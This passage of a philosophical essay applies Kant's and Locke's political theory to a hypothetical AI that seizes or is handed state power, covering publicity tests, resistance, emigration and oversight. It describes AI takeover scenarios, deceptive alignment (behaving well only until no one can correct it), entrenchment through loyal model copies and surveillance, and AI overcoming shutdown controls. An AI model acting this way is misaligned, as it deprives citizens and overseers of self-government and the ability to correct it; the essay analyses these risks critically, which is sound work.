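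A superintelligent AI might reply that it had predicted Anna's complaint and considered it before she thought of it. If that were true, the AI would learn nothing by letting her publish. But Kant has a second reason for allowing people to publish, which does not depend on the ruler's ignorance. He says that people need to be convinced by reason that the coercion they live under is lawful, and that they have a natural vocation to discuss matters that concern everyone. Without this freedom, they form secret societies (8:305). So Anna could still claim a right to publish, even if she had nothing to teach the AI. She would find it harder to assume that the AI meant well, since she might have no idea what it wanted.

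Under any ruler, Kant's freedom of the pen lets people publicly judge bad laws, but he forbids verbal as well as active resistance (8:305). Anna could publish an essay arguing that an AI should not make laws, but not instructions for cutting the cables to its data centre.

Refusal through representatives would be more fragile. Kant thinks that a parliament that never rejected any of the executive's demands would be a sure sign that the people were corrupt and their representatives venal (6:322). But refusal works only if the executive needs something from parliament. Kings needed money and soldiers. An AI with its own factories and robots might need neither, in which case parliament would achieve nothing by rejecting its budget.

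Kant also gives subjects a right to emigrate, because the state may not hold them back as if they were its property (6:338). Anna could take her tractor with her but not her field. (Hastie's translation allows her to sell the field and take the money, though the German text seems to deny this.) For someone living under an AI, emigration could be the most useful protection, since it does not require the ruler to listen, but it does require another country that will let them in. If a single AI governed the whole earth, Anna would still have the right but nowhere to go. If an AI ruled only part of the earth but locked the borders, it would be treating people as its property, which is a sign that they lack legal personality.

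Finally, rulers have a duty to reform. Kant distinguishes the form of a state, which he calls the letter of the original contract, from the contract's spirit. An old form may remain as long as people are used to it and think it necessary. But the ruler must change the way the state is governed, gradually if need be, until it agrees with the idea of a pure republic (6:340–341). Citizens of a republic protect their rights through their own deputies, so an AI ruler that was a person would have to work towards sharing its power with humans or giving it up, though nobody could force it to. An AI that was only a thing would have no duties, including this one.

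### Would the human people keep a claim to restoration?

Kant says that a deposed monarch who tries to regain his throne from exile keeps his right to it, because the rebellion against him was unjust. Humans living under an AI could make the same claim, and at first their case looks stronger. A monarch only represents the sovereign. When the French deposed Louis XVI, the people he had represented still existed and could find other representatives. An AI that makes itself lawgiver over humans displaces the people, in whom Kant says the supreme power originally resides (6:341). If an unjust rebellion cannot cancel a representative's right, an unjust takeover should not cancel the right of the people themselves.

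Other passages support this argument. Kant says that nobody can give away the right of supreme legislation (6:342), so humans could not have lost it by voting for the AI after its victory. He also says that even a defeated people that fought as an unjust enemy keeps its original right to unite into a commonwealth (6:349).

But Kant told Bouterwek that a people without institutions has no united will to assert (6:372). If the old president, a general in the hills and an online assembly of two million voters each proclaimed the restoration of human government, none of them could show that they spoke for the people. On Kant's view, only a legal procedure could settle that. An exiled king avoids this difficulty because he can decide by himself to fight for his throne.

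Most humans would also still be living under the AI, so if its regime were a civil condition, they would be its subjects. Kant considers subjects who fight for a deposed ruler when he discusses the Jacobite rising of 1745. Lord Balmerino and others took part because they believed they owed it to the exiled House of Stuart. Kant thinks these men were less guilty than those who joined for private gain, but that all of them deserved to die (6:333–334). If Anna joined an uprising out of sincere loyalty to human government, he would presumably respect her motives and still let the court condemn her.

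This reply is convincing if the AI has founded a civil condition. Humans then have a united will only through the existing institutions, and they have to pursue their claim by reform. But the AI could not tell them that the human people no longer matters. Its laws can bind humans only if those laws come from a will that includes humans, so the AI relies on the people's authority whenever it demands obedience.

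If the AI has not founded a civil condition, humans are in a state of nature and may require one another to form a new commonwealth, so they do not need a right to restore the old one. The old president would have no special claim to lead the new commonwealth, because his office disappeared with the old constitution. If a human parliament and its courts survived in one province, the people there would still have a government, so they would be defending a state rather than restoring one.

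Kant's position seems to favor an AI that destroys more parliaments, courts and parties, since fewer bodies would be left that could represent humans. The civil-condition reading limits this problem, because an AI that destroyed public institutions without replacing them would gain no claim to obedience. The problem would remain if the AI replaced them with good ones. Humans would then still be the source of its authority, but nobody would have the right to take that authority back by force.

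## How far does Kant's theory of right protect humans against AI?

Kant's theory could protect humans in two ways. An AI that accepted his principles would have reasons not to seize power or misuse it. Against an AI that rejected them, humans would need remedies, meaning ways to stop it or hold it accountable. In Anna's quarrel with Bernd, respect for the law keeps Bernd off the strip of land if he accepts that it is hers. If he doesn't, she needs a court and a bailiff, and after a takeover the AI might control both.

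### Plans that depend on secrecy

An AI that accepted Kant's theory would have to refuse to start a takeover. While a state's parliament and courts still settle disputes, seizing power from them would replace public law with the AI's private judgment. Even if the AI is not a subject of any state, Kant's limits on conquest and on forcing others into a civil condition rule out the seizure.

Kant also offers a test for injustice in the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace*. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the agent could not make its maxim public (8:381). Kant thinks that if announcing a plan would predictably turn everyone against it, the reason can only be that the plan threatens everyone with injustice.

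Kant applies the publicity test to rebellion. If people founding a state announced that they would use force against its head in certain cases, they would be claiming authority over him, so would-be rebels have to hide their maxim (8:382).

An AI that runs the power grid in Anna's country might plan to take over the government once the ministers cannot manage without it. If it told them, they would replace it while they still could. AI researchers worry about a similar case called deceptive alignment. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes this as a model appearing aligned during evaluation but pursuing different goals after deployment. An AI whose maxim was to behave well only until nobody could correct it could not publish that maxim and still succeed.

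Secrecy alone does not prove injustice. Police who plan to search a gang's warehouse have to keep the date secret, but they could publish their general maxim, that they search without warning when a judge approves, and it would still work.

The publicity test is less useful against the very powerful. Kant says that passing it does not show a maxim to be just, because someone with clearly superior power has no need to conceal his plans (8:384–385). A head of state can openly threaten to execute the ringleaders of any rebellion, since Kant assumes that his power is irresistible (8:382–383). An AI that nobody could switch off might likewise announce that it would abolish parliament. This would still be wrong for the other reasons, but the test would not show it. The test works best while the AI still has to fear what people would do if they knew its plans.

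### Designing an AI to respect humanity

Good intentions would not excuse a takeover either. Kant says it is a trick of false politics to treat a large state's swallowing of a small one as a trifle when it is done for the supposed good of the whole world. He says love of humanity and respect for people's rights are both duties, but only respect for rights is unconditional. In his view, politicians prefer to talk about benevolence because it lets them hand people's rights over to their superiors (8:385–386).

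In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) proposes building a similar priority into AI. Wright starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism that systems with fixed objectives may pursue them in ways their designers did not foresee. Russell would have an AI learn people's objectives from what they say and do, while always remaining uncertain about them. The more uncertain it was, the more reason it would have to ask before acting. Wright accepts this as an important innovation but asks how the AI should interpret human behaviour.

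Russell favours an economic model, in which people rank possible future lives and try to get the one they prefer. Wright objects that people can also act for moral reasons, and that they often fail to do what they know they should. If a patient refused a treatment she needs because she was afraid of the pain, Wright fears that an AI built on the economic model would decide that she "really" wants the treatment and force or manipulate her into having it. If she strongly objected to manipulation, it would at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. An AI that modelled her as autonomous in Kant's sense would assume that she wants to be happy and that the treatment would help, but not that she had chosen the treatment. It would first respect her refusal and then help her with her fear.

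Wright's proposal addresses one possible motive for a takeover. An AI might notice that voters keep choosing governments that make them worse off, and conclude that they really want it to govern instead. That inference would apply the economic model of the patient to the electorate. Under Wright's proposal, the AI could tell voters what it thought of their choices but would have to let them choose.

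Wright does not assume that the AI would act from respect, and holds that an autonomous machine always follows whatever incentives best satisfy its performance measures. Designers can program it to do what is right, but not to choose freely to do it because it is right. The AI's motive hardly matters for Right, but it matters a good deal for people's safety, because the AI's restraint would last only as long as its designers had specified the measures correctly and nobody had altered them. If this view of machines is correct, Kant's principles give reasons to the people who build and run an AI, but not to the AI itself.

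Respect for individual choices would also leave the AI without an answer when people disagree. Anna and Bernd are both autonomous, and both want the strip. For Kant, only public law can settle their dispute. An AI that respected humanity would therefore have to respect parliaments and courts as well as patients, and its designers would have to specify whose instructions it should follow when a minister and a judge gave it conflicting ones.

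### Rights without a remedy

None of this would stop an AI with other aims. If it ruled as sovereign, humans would keep the inalienable rights that Kant gives all subjects, but they could not rightfully defend those rights by force. Kant does let each person judge for himself whether the ruler has violated these rights (8:304).

A person can have a right that nobody can enforce. If a foreign ambassador with immunity drives into Anna's gate, he owes her for the damage even though no local court can make him pay. But the ambassador's own government can waive his immunity or recall him, whereas nobody has such authority over a sovereign.

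Anna instead has a standard for public criticism, the test of the original contract. She can use it to show her neighbours that a law is unjust, and an official may decide to resign after reading her. But these effects depend on someone with power being willing to listen. Without such a person, her rights would still make the AI's conduct wrong, but they would not change what it did.

### Does promised obedience reward usurpers?

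Critics could go further and say that Kant's doctrine makes humans less safe. If people promise in advance to obey whoever seizes power, they make seizing it more attractive. Kant knew that unscrupulous politicians counted on being able to justify a seizure of power afterwards. In the first appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, he says that great powers are not ashamed of such maxims, only of failing when they act on them (8:375).

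A calculation with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. Suppose that control of Anna's country is worth 100 to a usurper, who has a 30 percent chance of success and loses 20 on failure. If the population obeys after its defeat, the expected gain is

0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16.

Now suppose that the defeated population would resist, with strikes and sabotage that cost the usurper 80. The expected gain becomes

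0.3 × (100 − 80) − 0.7 × 20 = −8.

A usurper who cared only about expected gain would attack only people who were going to obey. With these numbers, resistance has to inflict a loss of more than about 53 on the usurper to make the attempt unprofitable.

Kant would reply that the duty to obey does not depend on deterrence. Subjects owe the new government obedience because it is the only public authority they have, even if their obedience encourages the next usurper. This reply is consistent with everything else he says, but it doesn't show that the encouragement is harmless. Perhaps more importantly, the calculation counts only how strikes and sabotage would hurt the usurper. They would also hurt Anna and her neighbours, who might prefer living under a bad government with courts to years of fighting.

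Kant's theory does provide some deterrence before the usurper wins. Subjects must obey the existing government when it calls on them to defend it, and the government may punish a failed rebellion severely. If the subjects' help cut the usurper's chance of success from 30 to 15 percent, the usurper's expected gain would be −2 even if everybody obeyed after a victory. The promise of obedience is also narrower if only a civil condition counts as a state. An AI that wants slaves would then gain nothing from the promise, though one that intends to govern by law would still benefit.

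Resistance deters only a power that it can hurt. The 80 represents lost taxes, idle factories and dead soldiers, and an AI with its own robots and power stations might lose almost none of these. If it lost only 5 to resistance, its expected gain would fall from 16 to 14.5, and it would still attack. A high chance of success also weakens deterrence. Even if resistance took the full 80, an attack would have a positive expected gain whenever the chance of success was above one half, and at 90 percent the expected gain would be 16 again. The charge against Kant is therefore serious for human usurpers and for AI systems that still depend on people. People's promise to obey would make little difference to an AI that did not need them.

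### Would a right to resist protect people better?

The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) argued that people have the right that Kant denied them. His *Second Treatise of Government* calls the people's power to replace a government that has betrayed its trust "the best fence against rebellion", because those in power are the most likely to use force against the laws and showing them the danger of doing so helps (section 226). This is the same idea as the second line of the calculation.

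Locke also denies that success creates a claim to obedience. In the *Second Treatise*, a usurper has no right to obedience until the people are free to consent to his rule and have done so (section 198). A conquered people may throw off its conqueror as soon as it has the courage and the opportunity (section 196). On this view, Anna would owe no obedience to an AI that had taken power and then held a referendum with its robots watching, however good its courts were.

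People can have a right to resist without having the power to do so. Locke says that a few oppressed people will rarely use the right, because they would be sure to perish (section 208). He expected opportunities to resist to arise anyway through "the change, weakness and accidents of human affairs" (section 224). Governments run out of money and armies mutiny, for example, but an AI regime might have fewer such accidents.

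Locke mocks the doctrine of passive obedience by imagining Ulysses in the cave of the Cyclops Polyphemus, telling his companions to submit quietly while the monster eats them (section 228). The joke is effective against Kant. But in Homer's story, the men escape because Polyphemus gets drunk, falls asleep and later has to open the cave to let his sheep out. If he had never slept and had kept no sheep, the right to fight that Locke defends would not have saved them.

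Locke's theory gives more protection at an earlier stage. He says people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it, since telling them to wait until they have lost their legislature is telling them to become slaves first and look after their liberty later (section 220). They can judge where a government is heading from a long series of its acts, much as passengers would realise their captain was taking them to Algiers if he kept returning to that course after every storm (section 210). Locke also holds that a ruler or legislature dissolves the government by subjecting its people to a foreign power (section 217).

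If an AI attacks from outside, Kant's subjects don't need a right to revolt, because their own government can shut the system down and they can help. Kant's and Locke's theories differ when the government itself is handing over power. Suppose that Anna's ministers give an AI the tax office one year and the police the next, and that the AI has begun to influence the elections that might have removed them. Locke would eventually allow the citizens to stop the ministers by force. Kant would allow them to publish, petition and vote, and their representatives to refuse to cooperate, but he would forbid any of them to use force while the civil condition lasts.

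This is an advantage for Locke, but people who wrongly believed that a hospital's scheduling system was one step in a takeover might burn down the hospital. Locke answers that people are slow to act and put up with many mistakes before they rebel (sections 223 and 225). If that is true, it makes his right of resistance safer under human governments, but people who are slow to act might also notice a gradual AI takeover only when it was too late to do anything about it.

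### Waiting for a ruler that may never leave

Since Kant rules out force, he relies on rulers to do their duty and reform the constitution, even against their own interests (8:372). He thought that a single ruler made this easier. The fewer people hold power, and the more fully they represent everyone else, Kant writes, the better a state's chances of becoming a republic through gradual reform. Frederick II of Prussia at least *said* that he was only the highest servant of the state (8:352–353). By this reasoning, a state ruled by a single AI would have a good chance of reform, because its subjects would have to persuade only one ruler.

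Kant acknowledges a sceptic's objection that someone who has power will not let the people prescribe laws to him (8:371). But human rulers die, they depend on soldiers and officials, and public criticism can embarrass them. These facts make reform more likely even under a ruler who doesn't care about his duty.

An AI regime might escape all of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that no regime can easily guarantee the loyalty of its human supporters, but that it could guarantee the loyalty of AI supporters much more easily. It could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. A world government that used such methods and had no rival states might last for an extremely long time. AI also makes opponents easier to find. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that states watched their subjects long before AI,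 but that AI dramatically reduces the money and labour this takes. A secret police force would then need fewer people, so there would be fewer who might refuse an order.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the opposite view, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because it crosses borders and no state, however harsh, can frighten a nonhuman system into confessing or complying. Rulers would also face a growing number of citizens who resented that their work was no longer needed. The argument concerns human rulers who lose control of their AI systems, so it is less reassuring if one of those systems is the ruler. But an AI ruler might also have trouble controlling other AI systems, including later versions of itself. Permanent rule is therefore a possibility to guard against, but nobody has shown that it would be the normal result of a takeover.

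Kant did argue against permanence itself. He says that if a people made a law fixing certain religious doctrines and forms of worship for ever, the law would be void, because it would stop later generations from correcting mistakes and making progress (8:305). By the same reasoning, it would be wrong for an AI to lock in a constitution, even a good one that everyone alive at the time had approved. Similarly, Kant allows states to delay certain reforms in their relations with one another, but not to postpone them to a day that never comes (8:347).

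If an AI ruler ignored this argument, Anna's great-grandchildren could only complain, and they might not want to. Kant observes that people become content with any constitution that lasts long enough, whatever its faults, because they come to judge their rights by what they are used to (8:305–306).

Kant's view of history adds a further difficulty. He thinks that when a revolution happens, wise politicians should treat it as a call of nature to make fundamental reforms, not as an excuse for more oppression (8:373). So revolutions, which Kant forbids, sometimes push rulers towards the reforms he hopes for. Hoffman, in *Obedience, Justice & Progress*, argues that Kant's ban on revolution is inconsistent with his view of history and with the duty to work for political progress. If human beings are as selfish as Kant says, Hoffman argues, people cannot always wait for progress from above, and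 in some societies they should have a right to resist. Kant can avoid a strict contradiction, because a wrong act may have good results. But if an AI made revolution impossible, it would remove the pressure that revolutions put on rulers, and reform would depend entirely on the AI's goals.

### Why checks might fail together

The discussion so far has assumed an AI that took power. Rost considers a far more favourable arrangement, in which humans give a superintelligent system a limited job, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty, and the system at least tries to do it. Human institutions keep all other powers, can suspend or end the system's role, and must renew its mandate periodically.

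Rost evaluates this arrangement on six dimensions drawn from political theory and AI safety research. It has structural failures on four of them, meaning failures that come from the gap in ability and would appear however people built the system.

| Dimension | What it requires | What goes wrong | Rost's diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions. | Humans could not follow the AI's reasoning even with full access to it. | Structural, and needs new theory |
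| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what the institution does. | The AI could interfere as it liked, whatever the rules said. | Structural, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | The institution acts only where more local bodies cannot. | The AI does almost everything better, so its mandate keeps growing. | Structural, but better institutions might repair it |
| Resilience | The wider system survives if one part fails. | Everything depends on a single AI. | Structural, but better institutions might repair it |
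| Accountability | The institution explains itself and faces sanctions. | Overseers cannot evaluate its explanations or its performance. | Depends mainly on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct the system or shut it down. | The AI could overcome the controls. | Depends on technical progress, though this is open to dispute |

Rost suggests protecting subsidiarity through legal limits on the AI's mandate, enforced by independent reviewers. Several AI systems could check one another to provide resilience. Both repairs seem reasonable, but the reviewers would have to resist a legislature that kept voting to give the AI new tasks because it had done the old ones well. The checking systems would also need different aims, or they might all make the same mistake.

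Rost's most interesting claim is that checks which normally work separately would begin to fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions poorly, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether inflation has met the target and appoint someone else. Suppose a committee of Anna's parliament receives an AI's plan for managing the country's rivers. If the members can't follow the reasoning, they can't tell whether the explanation is honest, whether a good harvest was due to the plan, or when they ought to overrule it. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on the overseers' ability to judge the AI for themselves.

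Kant's peaceful remedies, which Rost doesn't discuss, have the same kind of weakness. Complaint, refusal and emigration put pressure on a king because he needs his subjects, so an AI that didn't need anyone could ignore all three.

Rost describes the argument as political theory, and it contains no measurements. The failures are sorted into categories by reasoning, and each dimension is illustrated with one existing institution. Rost also calls a gap in ability "radical" when it undermines the checks that work under smaller gaps, so the claim that radical gaps undermine those checks is partly true by definition. Whether any actual AI would create such a gap, and in which areas of government, remains an empirical question.

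Rost considers the objection that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn a superintelligent authority. Rost replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely meet the standard of accountability. An American court's use of a secret algorithm in sentencing partly fails the standard of legitimacy. These results show that the standards don't condemn everything, but they don't remove the worry about the definition of "radical".

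People can also sometimes judge a decision without following the reasoning behind it, because Kant's test of the original contract applies to laws, not to the lawgiver's thoughts. If the AI's river plan made small farmers pay for dams and exempted large estates of the same kind, Anna could see that a whole people would never agree to it, even if she understood none of the hydrology. It would be harder for her to see unfairness in the hydrology itself, such as a forecast that always sent floods towards the hill farms.

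Researchers could test part of Rost's claim by giving a parliamentary committee AI-written plans with hidden errors and varying how far the subject exceeds the members' knowledge. If Rost is right, the members' abilities to find the errors, judge the results and decide when to intervene should all decline at roughly the same point. If they could still judge the results after losing track of the reasoning, at least one check would remain.
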